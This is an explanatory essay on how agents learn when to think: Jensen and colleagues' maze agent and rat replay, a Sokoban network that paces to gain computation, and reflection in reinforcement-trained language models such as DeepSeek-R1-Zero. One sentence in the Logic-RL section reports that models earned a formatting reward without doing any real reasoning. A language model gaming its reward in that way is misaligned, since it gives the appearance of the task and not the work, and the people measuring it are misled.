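To calculate the value of its next computation exactly, an agent would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow, and all their possible results. In the maze, it would need to know how likely an imagined route is to reveal a detour. To find out, it would have to imagine the routes and see where they lead, so it would finish the thinking before it could judge whether the thinking was worthwhile. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that Russell and Wefald recognised this problem as intractable, meaning that solving it exactly takes an impractical amount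 of work.

The calculation also uses resources. Horvitz and Breese point out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that an agent can't use the resources it devotes to reasoning about its reasoning to carry out the solution. If it tried to calculate whether the first calculation was worthwhile, it would face the same question about the second.

Russell and Wefald suggested learning to approximate the value of a computation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that does this. It estimates the value as a weighted sum of quantities that are easier to work out, including the gain from one more computation, the gain from perfect information and the penalty for computing. The designers chose this form, and the program learns the weights that earn the most reward after subtracting the penalties. In a task where it gathered evidence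 before making a yes-or-no prediction, the program performed at most 5.19% below the optimum. It also did about 20% better on average than the one-step rule in cases where gathering evidence more than once was worthwhile.

An agent doesn't need any such estimate if thinking is one more action it can choose, like an extra lever for the animal in the tone example. In each kind of situation, it can keep running averages of the total reward that follows thinking and the total reward that follows moving. Thinking leads to less reward than moving where it wastes time, and more where it prevents detours. The difference between the averages approximates the value of computation and already accounts for the time spent thinking, although the agent has never estimated the chance of a detour. Many learning methods don't store even these averages, and instead adjust the policy directly to make thinking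 more likely in situations where more reward than usual has followed it. The agent then relies on a habit learned from many earlier choices instead of a calculation at each choice. This habit can be wrong in a situation that only looks like the earlier ones.

### A maze in which thinking takes time

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) gave this choice to a recurrent meta-RL agent in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. Their maze is a 4-by-4 grid with internal walls and wrapped edges, so an agent that leaves on the right reappears on the left. Each episode lasts 20 simulated seconds and has a new layout and a new hidden goal. The agent explores until it finds the goal and earns a reward, and the program then moves it to a random square. For the rest of the episode, the agent earns another reward each time it returns to the goal. Each journey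 to the goal is a trial.

The agent is a network of 100 recurrent units. Its inputs are its location, its last action and reward, the positions of the walls and the time elapsed. At each step it either moves one square, which takes 400 ms, or performs a rollout, which takes 120 ms. In a rollout, the network samples an imagined move from its policy, predicts which square the move leads to, samples another move from there, and so on. The rollout ends after eight moves or on reaching the square that the network predicts is most likely to be the goal. On the next step, the network receives the imagined moves as an extra input, along with one bit indicating whether they reached that square. The rollout doesn't move the agent, but this input changes the network's activations and so may change its next choice.

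The reward does not penalise rollouts, so their only drawback is the time they take. An agent that never thinks can make 50 moves in an episode, and each rollout takes three-tenths as long as a move. Jensen and colleagues trained five copies of the agent for 8 million episodes each, with mazes drawn from about 270 million possible ones, and then froze the weights. Most of the test mazes were therefore new to the agents.

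### When the agents chose to think

After training, the agents performed rollouts on about 30% of their steps, sometimes several in a row. They performed more rollouts when the goal was far away and early in a trial, when they needed a new route. They were about 10 percentage points more likely to perform another rollout after one that missed the goal than after one that reached it.

Jensen and colleagues tested whether this timing mattered. The agents earned less reward when they could not perform rollouts, and also when they had to perform the same number at random moments, so part of the benefit came from thinking at the right time. But random timing is a weak control, since a fixed rule such as "think at the start of a trial and whenever the goal is far away" would probably beat it too. A stricter control would shuffle the rollouts only among steps with the same distance to the goal and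 the same place in the trial.

The amount of thinking also changed during training, much as the value of computation would predict. Rollouts first became rarer than chance, probably because the agents could not yet predict the maze well or use what they imagined. They then became common, and later declined as the agents' immediate choices improved. Smaller networks performed more rollouts than larger ones, even at equal reward. Since a rollout adds no new information about the maze, it can only make up for what the network has not learned. MuZero's Atari results are consistent with this, since the trained policy gained little from further search.

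### How a rollout changed the next move

To measure the effect of rollouts, Jensen and colleagues stopped each agent just after it first found the goal and made it perform a fixed number of rollouts. The more it performed, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to return to the goal. Most of this improvement disappeared when the researchers blanked out the results of the rollouts, so the agents were using what they had imagined and not merely benefiting from a few extra processing steps.

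The researchers also compared two rollouts from the same situation, one that reached the imagined goal and one that missed it. A successful rollout made the agent more likely to take the first move it had imagined, and an unsuccessful one made it less likely. The agent learned this response without anyone programming it. Training did not adjust the weights to make the rollouts more informative, because the learning algorithm treated them as part of the environment.

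Ordinary reinforcement learning changes an agent's weights in a similar way, making actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less. Jensen and colleagues found that a rollout changed the network's activations in much the way such an update would. Agents with longer rollouts reacted less to success and more to failure. This fits the account, since a longer imagined route is more likely to reach the goal, which makes success less surprising.

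This is reflection in the same sense as AlphaZero's search, but here the network learned from reward how to revise its choice. The designers supplied only the means of testing that choice.

### The comparison with people

Jensen and colleagues also had 94 people play the game, with a bonus for each completed trial. They estimated each person's thinking time before a move by allowing for how long that person took to see the screen and press a key when it showed the best route. Like the agents, people thought longer when they were further from the goal and before the first move of a trial.

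The researchers made the agents follow each person's path and recorded the probability of a rollout at every square. This probability had a correlation of 0.186 with the person's thinking time, which accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in thinking times. Distance to the goal alone had a stronger correlation with thinking time, at 0.272. When the researchers controlled for distance, the correlation between rollout probability and thinking time fell to 0.070. It fell to 0.027 when they also controlled for the move's position in the trial.

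Single pauses are noisy, so no model is likely to predict them very well. Even so, nearly all of the resemblance comes from both people and agents thinking more when a route is long or new. Any system that had roughly learned the value of computation would probably do the same, so the match is weak evidence that people and agents share a mechanism. The two also learned the task very differently, since people played well from the start after reading the instructions, while the agents needed millions of episodes.

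Another 49 people played in mazes with ordinary edges, where the routes were about equally long. They thought for less time and earned more than the people in the wrapped mazes. Jensen and colleagues suggest that people's immediate choices were worse in the unfamiliar wrapped mazes, which would give them more to gain from thinking.

### Replay in rats

When a rat sits still, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, sometimes fire in the same order as they would if the rat were running along a path. Neuroscientists call this replay. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings that Widloski and Foster made from three rats over 37 sessions. Each rat kept returning to a "home" well in an arena for chocolate milk. The arena's walls and the home well changed between sessions.

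The replays resembled the agents' rollouts. They crossed walls less often than expected by chance and passed through the home well more often. After a replay that reached home, the rat's next move matched the first replayed move about 62% of the time, compared with 40% after other replays. When a rat produced several replays in one pause, the later ones were more likely to reach home. The effects that depend on a known goal were absent when the rat was about to leave for a well it could not predict.

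It is unclear whether rats use replay to plan. A rat may already have decided where to go, and that decision could explain both the replay and the movement. The researchers could read the agents' policy before and after a rollout, but nobody can do this with a rat. Gillespie and colleagues argued in 2021 that replay reflects particular past experiences rather than a plan for the next choice. There is evidence for both views in humans. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more strongly when planning was more useful. After feedback, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, which would help preserve their memory of those paths.

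The rat data also can't show whether an animal thinks when the benefit is worth the time it takes. The next reward became available only after a delay of 5 to 15 seconds, so a rat could think during the delay without losing time. Rats did not stay longer at the previous well when the next one was further away. At most, the comparison supports the account of what a rollout does, not of how an animal decides to begin one.

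### What training contributed

Jensen and colleagues gave their agents the option to think and designed the rollouts. Each rollout was up to eight moves from the agent's own policy, followed by a bit indicating success. They also set the duration of a rollout at 120 ms. At 240 ms, a rollout would have needed a 15% chance of avoiding the four-move detour to save as much time as it took. They trained the network's world model with separate objectives for predicting the next square and the location of the goal. The agents learned from reward when to think, how many rollouts to perform and what to do with the results. Jensen and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues' 2018 model of the prefrontal cortex could also run for several steps before a choice, but that the experimenters set the number of steps. By contrast, *Pacing outside the box* describes a Sokoban agent that had no thinking action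 and often paced about before tackling a level.

The timing of the agents' thinking is thus emergent, although the act of thinking is not. No separate component controls the timing, because a rollout is one of the actions that the network can choose. The agents can't report anything in words, but an observer can read the probability of a rollout directly from the network's output. This probability shows only a tendency to think. A probe could test whether the activations also contain an estimate of how much the thinking would help.

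The agent may time much of its thinking by public cues, since anyone who knows where the goal is can see how far away it is. Its response to failed rollouts is better evidence of monitoring, because whether a rollout fails depends on the agent's own policy and beliefs about the maze, and an onlooker who saw only the maze would not know the result. Researchers could also run the swap test from the first section on the five trained copies, comparing each copy's thinking with its own poor immediate choices and with those of the other copies.

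### Other learned controllers

Hamrick and colleagues let an agent control its own imagination before Jensen and colleagues did. Their 2017 metacontroller learns how many steps of imagination to run. Thinker, by Chung and colleagues (2023), and its successor Dynamic Thinker (2025) let an agent decide when to use a learned world model to imagine alternative courses of action.

These designs need to penalize thinking, or the agent would have no reason to stop. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) proposes subtracting a penalty for computing from the reward. Its example is a solar panel whose controller gathers energy by following the sun and uses energy to compute, so net energy is a natural reward. In most tasks, the designer has to choose how many points to deduct for each second of computing, and that choice largely determines how much the agent will think.

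*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) avoids setting such a penalty by using games that don't pause for the player. In its versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the game advances frame by frame while an AlphaZero-style search runs. A small additional network, the gate, chooses how long to plan, from one to four frames. Until the search finishes, the program plays moves straight from its policy network, which take about 2 ms each to compute. Choosing four frames instead of one therefore allows 128 simulations rather than 32, but the program makes three moves without search. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays the same while the player thinks, but the player's clock runs down.

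The gate learns from what happens in the game. If it chooses *k* frames, its return is the reward collected during those frames plus the discounted value of the situation at the end. A ghost that catches Pac-Man during a long search lowers this return, so no separate penalty for thinking is needed. Muppidi and colleagues report that the gate outperformed fixed budgets and hand-written rules across all five games. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the search runs 32 simulations per frame on average whatever the gate chooses, so the improvement there must come from when the program plans at length rather than from more total computation. The gate also limits the regress, because running it takes far less time than a search.

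The gate receives the state of the game, the planner's internal features and the planner's value estimate. Muppidi and colleagues say these inputs include a summary of the planner's confidence. The value estimate alone is a poor measure of that confidence. KataGo, for example, rated lost games as almost certain wins. The internal features may carry more information about how reliable the planner is, and comparing this gate with one that receives only the state of the game would show how much they contribute.

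The gate has less control than Jensen's much smaller network in one respect, because it sets the length of a search before the search begins and can't react to what the search finds. In the earlier example of the capture and the retreat, the reason to keep searching appeared only after the program had found a strong reply to the capture. Jensen's agents choose again after every rollout, so they can keep thinking if the last imagined route failed.

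## An agent that found its own way to gain thinking time

Jensen's agents could pause to think because their designers gave them an action for it. A network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban had no such action, and its training penalised every step. It still learned to delay its first important pushes by walking in circles.

### Why one push can ruin a level

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The agent pushes a box one square by walking into it, but can't pull one. A box in a corner can't be moved again, and a box against a wall can usually only slide along it. Even a push onto a target can be a mistake if the box then blocks the way to another target. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing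 a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network in 2019, in *An investigation of model-free planning*. The network has no world model or search procedure, and ordinary model-free reinforcement learning sets all its weights. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that it still outperforms MuZero at Sokoban.

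The network is recurrent and keeps a set of activations for every square of the board in each of three layers. At every step, an encoder converts the picture of the board into numbers and passes them to all three layers. The first layer updates its activations using the picture, its own earlier activations and the latest output of the third layer. The second layer then updates from the first, and the third from the second. The network runs through this sequence three times, making nine updates in all, before a final stage turns the result into move probabilities. The activations carry over from one move to the next.

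In each update, a square receives information mainly from its immediate neighbours. The network also has a shortcut that spreads a summary of the whole board, but the details of a route have to travel square by square. A long route may therefore take several steps to work out.

Researchers can give the network extra thinking time by showing it the same picture again and discarding its move. The board doesn't change, but the activations go through nine more updates. Six of these waiting steps add 54 updates. A network without memory would gain nothing from waiting, because it would repeat the same computation each time.

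### Six steps of waiting

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network for two billion steps on 900,000 levels. Six waiting steps at the start of a level increased the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, gives the figures for three degrees of difficulty.

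| Levels | Solved without waiting | Solved after six waiting steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as in training | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Medium | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| Hard | 42.8% | 49.7% |

Much of the improvement comes from avoiding hasty pushes. On the levels that the network solved only after waiting, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. In one of these levels, it blocked one box's route while pushing another towards its target. After six waiting steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for both. Longer waits eventually stop helping, and performance on medium levels fell slightly beyond 16 steps.

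### Reading the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes, which use only weighted sums of activations, to find out what changes while the network waits. The most useful probe uses the activations for a single square to predict the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. The predictions for all the squares together form a map of the planned pushes.

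They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right) with recall *R* (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The box probe scored 86.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. It predicted about 90% of pushes correctly even 50 steps ahead. The plans it decoded became longer and more accurate over successive waiting steps.

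The researchers then edited the activations to see whether the agent would follow a changed plan. If *h* stands for the activations at a square and *p* for the probe's weights for the desired direction, the edited activations were

*h*′ = *h* + *p* × max(0, α − *h*·*p*) / |*p*|².

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's reading *h*·*p* to a chosen level α. The agent pushed the box in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Some attempts failed because the new direction would have got the box stuck, and the agent did not push it that way. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

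A similar probe for the agent's own future moves scored 72.3, but editing the activations with it worked only 20.7% of the time by the same generous count. So the network uses the box plan to decide what to do, while much of the information the second probe detects seems to have little influence on that decision.

### Walking in circles

When nobody makes the agent wait, it sometimes walks a few squares and returns to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 instances on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps.

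Rough arithmetic shows how this could pay. A level solved in 30 moves earns 4 for the boxes and 10 for finishing, minus 3 for the steps, which makes 11. If the agent places three boxes but has made the fourth impossible, it earns 3 − 12 = −9 by the time limit of 120 steps. The difference is 20 points, and a circle of four moves costs 0.4, so it pays for itself if it raises the chance of solving the level by more than two percentage points. (Training also discounted later rewards by 3% per step, which makes delay more expensive and raises this threshold.)

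However, circling at the start of every level would be a poor habit. On the unfiltered levels, six waiting steps raised the solve rate by only 0.4 percentage points, which adds 0.08 to the expected reward by the same arithmetic, while six steps of walking reduce it by 0.6. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent was already free to pace in the runs without forced waiting. But it suggests that training would favour pacing only if the agent did it mainly where the extra computation helped, which would mean responding to the value of computation described in the previous section.

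Some of the circles are probably left over from imperfect training, since reinforcement learning often leaves inefficient habits in place. On a level built with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and then went left. That looks more like wavering between two plans than a useful delay.

Most circles don't fit this explanation well. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the circles in the first five steps. In another test, the researchers made the agent wait just as it was about to walk a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, at least the next 30 steps were the same as those it had taken after circling. The median solution in the training levels is 30 steps long, so the circle had often given the agent only extra time. An agent with a smaller version of the network, with one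 layer and one update per step, also walked in circles, and waiting removed about 60% of its early ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new versions of the agent with a waiting action. The penalty for waiting ranged from 0.05 to 0.1, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. The agents waited more and circled less when the penalty for waiting was smaller, but the total time they spent on the two stayed roughly constant. This is weaker evidence than the forced-waiting tests, because an agent that delayed for no good reason would also learn to delay in whichever way was penalized least. The share of levels solved also varied between 60% and 70% across these versions.

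On hard levels, the agent tended to pace in circles when its plan was still poor. The F1 score of the probe for box pushes averaged 51.1 at the start of a circle and 68.1 at the same point in episodes where the agent was not circling. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 otherwise. But a poor plan has more room for improvement, so the faster rise may be due to the worse starting plans and not to the circling. A fairer comparison would match circling and non-circling steps by plan quality.

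The results make it likely that most early circles serve to gain computing time, as Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, though they accept that a small fraction may be accidental. It is less certain how much reward the agent gains by circling. A direct test would be to prevent the agent from circling, without giving it extra computing time to compensate, and count how many more levels it fails.

### Is the agent responding to its own state?

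Forced waiting also changes the agent's internal state without changing what it sees, which is difficult to do in a network without memory. After six waiting steps, the activations have changed but the picture is exactly the same, so nothing visible in the level can explain why most of the early circles disappear.

The agent might be responding only to a count of steps. In their informal notes on what each part of the network does, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a set of activations that rises steadily through the level, as if it tracked time. An agent could circle until this clock reached a certain point without monitoring its plan. A clock alone can't explain why plans are worse at the start of circles than at the same step in other episodes, but a clock combined with a visible sign that the level is hard might. To decide between these explanations, researchers could let the network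 wait for six steps, then return the plan to its unfinished state without resetting the clock. If the agent started circling again, it would be responding to the plan.

### The probe for pacing

If the agent controls its thinking time in this way, we might expect its network to represent when it is pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the agent was moving in a circle. The probe's F1 score was 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always guessing "yes". They take this as a sign that the network does not represent whether the agent is in a circle.

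The probe did find some information, though. Always guessing "yes" gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of steps that belong to circles, so its score of 12.8 implies that this share was about 7%. A probe could score 31 by finding 31% of those steps and being right in 31% of its positive predictions, more than four times as often as random guesses.

The probe's training data also left out the first five steps of every episode, because the plan is still forming then. Most circles start in those steps, so the probe learned from the remaining minority, which may well include a higher proportion of accidental ones. A probe trained on the opening steps would be a better test.

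A linear probe could also miss a sign that two routes are competing. The probe computes a weighted sum, which can show how active each route is but can't in general show how closely matched they are, because that depends on the absolute difference between their activity levels. "Currently in a circle" may also be the wrong thing to test for. It describes the agent's path as an onlooker would see it, and at the start of a circle it depends on moves the agent has not yet made. To decide whether to delay, the agent would need only some indication that its plan was not ready.

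So the agent may have a metacognitive strategy even though nobody has found a variable that clearly represents it. The agent's designers didn't write the strategy in, and the agent can't report it, but it may still be explicit in the sense of being a separate component or being decodable.

The same group's work on planning gives good reason to be cautious about negative results. In the first paper, they reported with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and choose between them. They had found no sign that it represented competing plans at the same time, and a probe for the value of each plan had failed. When they studied the weights directly for the later paper, they found two routes active at once and a mechanism that selects one of them.

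### How the network stores and builds a plan

Bush and colleagues trained another copy of the network and probed it. Probes that were given the activations for a single square did almost as well as probes that were also given those for the eight squares around it, and both did far better than probes that were given only the board. The network therefore seems to store the planned push for each square in that square's activations.

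Bush and colleagues then decoded the plan at successive moments and watched it grow. Chains of planned pushes extended forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often for several boxes at once. In one level, the network began planning an obvious route, abandoned it when it turned out to be blocked, and formed a longer one. They compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both the start and the goal until the two paths meet. They base the comparison on examples, but the later paper explains how the weights produce this pattern.

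The network has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid of activations with one number for every square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand.

| What the channels hold | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of boxes in one direction | 20 |
| Future moves of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
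| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning found | 21 |

They call the first three groups path channels. High activity at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means the agent will push a box to the right from there. To test whether the 59 path channels carry the plan, they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute their activity from the current picture. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

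The network builds a path by copying activity from square to square. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and its target is in column 6, so the agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The weights that process the picture first activate the "box right" channel near the objects they detect, here at column 2 for the box and column 5 for the target. Other weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then copy activity one square forwards, from column 2 to column 3, and one square backwards, from column 5 to column 4. The channel is now active at all four squares, so the path is complete.

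A second set of kernels handles routes with corners by copying activity from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so the plan usually turns only when it can't continue straight ahead. The kernels also contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after each push, even though no one trained the network to predict this.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The kernels that extend a promising path also copy negative activity back along a blocked path, erasing it step by step. In a large test level, the network traced a route backwards from the target, continued straight at a junction and eventually hit a wall. Negative activity spread back from the wall and weakened the route at the junction, so a side route took over and led to a solution. When the researchers changed the negative activity at the wall to positive,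 the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

When two routes for a box compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square until only the stronger one stays active. Removing the weights that cause this suppression left both routes active. A separate set of long-term path channels does not compete this way, so the network can store a later push across a square where a different push has to come first.

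The network usually chooses the shortest route, but only because short routes tend to connect first. When the researchers set up a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, and started the network with each two squares from completion, it chose the longer one. Activity in the path channels therefore shows how well established a route is, and apparently not how long it is.

This mechanism also limits how much thinking helps. The network solved levels with a long zigzag corridor up to a size of 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, no matter how many waiting steps it had. Activity fades as it travels along a path, and waiting doesn't restore it. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved such levels up to 25 by 25.

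### What nobody has located

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial. They can't explain the 21 unlabelled channels, how the network decides to switch from one box to another and back, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it selects. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more copies of the network with different random starting weights, so the planning method is probably not an accident of one training run. But all five copies have the same design and play the same game. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, report planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents that forage for food, but their analysis did not trace it to particular weights.

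The researchers also have not found what makes the agent pace away from the boxes and back, though they can trace a planned push from the path channels to the channels that select the agent's next move.

The agent may have no separate mechanism for pacing. The channels for its own path partly copy the plan for the boxes. While the box routes are incomplete or competing, no push may have strong support, but the agent has to move because it has no waiting action. Training would discourage a premature push much more than a harmless step, so the agent would tend to wander until one route had enough support. The unfinished plan would then serve as the monitor, although it contains only information about boxes. In such a network, a probe for how complete or contested the plan is would succeed, even though a probe for "pacing" could fail.

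This is speculation, but the path channels make it testable. Researchers could write a finished plan into them at the first step and see whether the agent stops circling, or weaken a finished plan in the middle of a level and see whether the agent starts circling.

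## Reflection in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model can do more computation before it answers by writing more text. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. Each pass also uses the text written so far, so the model can build on earlier results. The Sokoban agent gained extra passes by walking in circles, but it could not write "wait, let me check that step". Researchers call the text that a model writes before its answer reasoning text, or chain of thought. If that text describes what the network is doing, which is a separate question, the monitoring is explicit in the fourth sense, meaning that it can be reported in words.

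The best-known evidence that reward can produce such reflection comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model built by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a network with 671 billion parameters. A base model has learned to predict the next token in a very large collection of text and has had little or no further training. Developers usually then train it on worked examples of good answers, but Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

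A fixed prompt told the model to reason first and then answer, with each part between its own pair of tags. The prompt didn't mention checking or reconsidering. The questions had answers that a program could verify, such as maths problems with a definite result and programming tasks with test cases. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A response received one reward for a correct answer and another of equal weight for using the tags properly, but nothing for the content of its reasoning.

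The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the responses to the same question with each other. If response *i* earned the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose all 16 responses use the tags properly and four reach the right answer. Each correct response has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one response is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If none is correct, all 16 receive the same reward, so there are no differences to learn from.

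The algorithm strengthens every token in a correct response because the reward doesn't identify which ones were responsible for the answer. A useless phrase appears about equally often in right and wrong responses, so its gains and losses roughly cancel over many questions. But a check that catches errors appears more often in right responses, so it becomes more common. Rewarding answers alone can therefore strengthen reflection, but only if the model already reflects sometimes.

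### The results and the "aha moment"

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors. During training, the model's responses also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

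In one example from partway through training, the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides twice, got a fourth-degree equation, then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues also use "aha moment" for a sudden rise during training in how often the model wrote "wait" when reflecting. They conclude that reflection and self-verification seemed to emerge organically.

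The designers still influenced how much reasoning the model produced. They limited responses to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the limit. Accuracy and response length jumped at that step, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the new limit.

DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's more polished model, is weaker evidence that reflection emerges from reinforcement learning. Before that stage, DeepSeek trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational, humanlike reasoning, so it may have learned to reflect by imitating them.

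### Reflection before reinforcement learning

R1-Zero had no such examples, but its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, already reflected. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base model 500 maths problems. They counted reflective responses by combining a search for phrases such as "double-check" with another language model's judgement. The base model produced a fair number, including one in which it broke off a calculation with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested also reflected. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have amplified an existing behaviour.

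Liu and colleagues also found that scores before training can depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks when given only the question, and 0.0% with R1-Zero's prompt. Reinforcement learning with that prompt would at first recover an ability that the prompt had suppressed. This problem may be smaller for DeepSeek-V3 Base, which answered questions more reliably with R1-Zero's prompt than without it.

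In a smaller experiment, reflection increased gradually. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. A fully correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2. Correct formatting added a point and incorrect formatting subtracted one. Over the first 1,000 steps, average response length grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens. Words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more common.

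Some reflection had appeared by step 10, probably too early for reward to have created it. The model had also learned to follow instructions from examples before Xie and colleagues began reinforcement learning. Their formatting rule required genuine reasoning between the tags, because models had earned the reward without any under earlier versions of the rule. They therefore rewarded visible reasoning, though not reflection.

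The best evidence on the other side comes from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trained ten base models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no reward for format. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking (dropping an approach that isn't working) rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%, which Zeng and colleagues describe as reflection emerging from scratch. The model's average score across several maths benchmarks rose from 27.6% to 49.6%.

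However, a reflection rate near 0% still gives training something to amplify. If a model writes eight responses to each of 8,000 problems and reflects in 0.1% of the responses, a single pass through the problems produces 64 reflective responses. Any that are the only correct responses to hard questions will have large advantages. The Mistral result shows that rewarding correct answers can turn a very rare behaviour into a regular strategy, but it doesn't show that reward created the behaviour.

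Accuracy can also improve without more reflection. Qwen-2.5-7B already verified and backtracked often, and these behaviors hardly changed during training, yet its average score rose from 40.3% to 55.2%.

### Why longer responses are weak evidence

Mistral-7B, another of the models that Zeng and colleagues trained, wrote longer responses as training went on, but many of them were incoherent. Responses can also grow longer because of the learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual form of GRPO divides each response's effect by its length. If two wrong responses have the same negative advantage and one is ten times as long, each token in the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one does. Training therefore favours longer wrong responses and shorter correct ones, since each token in a short correct response gets a larger share of the credit.

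Liu and colleagues tested a corrected version of GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Responses still grew longer as the reward rose, but they no longer kept growing after improvement slowed. The corrected version performed about as well as the original, and its wrong responses were much shorter. The growth in R1-Zero's responses could thus be partly a side effect of GRPO, but measuring how much would require training another model of R1-Zero's size.

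### Why this is a weaker test than AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned to play without any human games, but R1-Zero's base model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people question their assumptions, notice mistakes and correct them. When R1-Zero writes "wait", it is using a form of self-correction that people invented.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent even there. But a base model is trained on far more documents than that, so its training data still includes many examples of both. DeepSeek left out worked examples because human patterns might limit the model, and that concern applies to pretraining too.

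Heyes and colleagues argue that people learn explicit metacognition from others. A language model may learn something similar from text, although imitating expressions of doubt doesn't require any monitoring. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to use these expressions where they help. The increase in R1-Zero's reflection is emergent in the sense used here, because nobody programmed it or rewarded it directly. But the experiment provides little evidence that reward could have produced reflection without human examples.

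To test that, researchers could train a base model only on text without self-correction and then apply the same reinforcement learning. Filtering the text thoroughly would be difficult and might also remove much of the reasoning that the model needs to solve the problems.

### Why some models improve and others don't

Gandhi and colleagues ran a smaller test along these lines using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave identical reinforcement learning to two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both were poor at the game at first, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

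Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' responses: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning, and its verification and backtracking increased as its score rose. This was only a correlation, and other differences between the models could have explained it, so the researchers changed Llama's behaviour before its reinforcement learning and compared the results.

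| Llama's preparation before reinforcement learning | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Examples with the four behaviours | as good as Qwen, or better |
| Examples with the four behaviours and only wrong answers | same as with correct answers |
| Examples with empty reasoning | about 30–35% |
| Examples padded with meaningless text to the same length | about 30–35% |
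| Maths text rich in the four behaviours | similar to Qwen |
| Maths text with little of the four behaviours | limited improvement |

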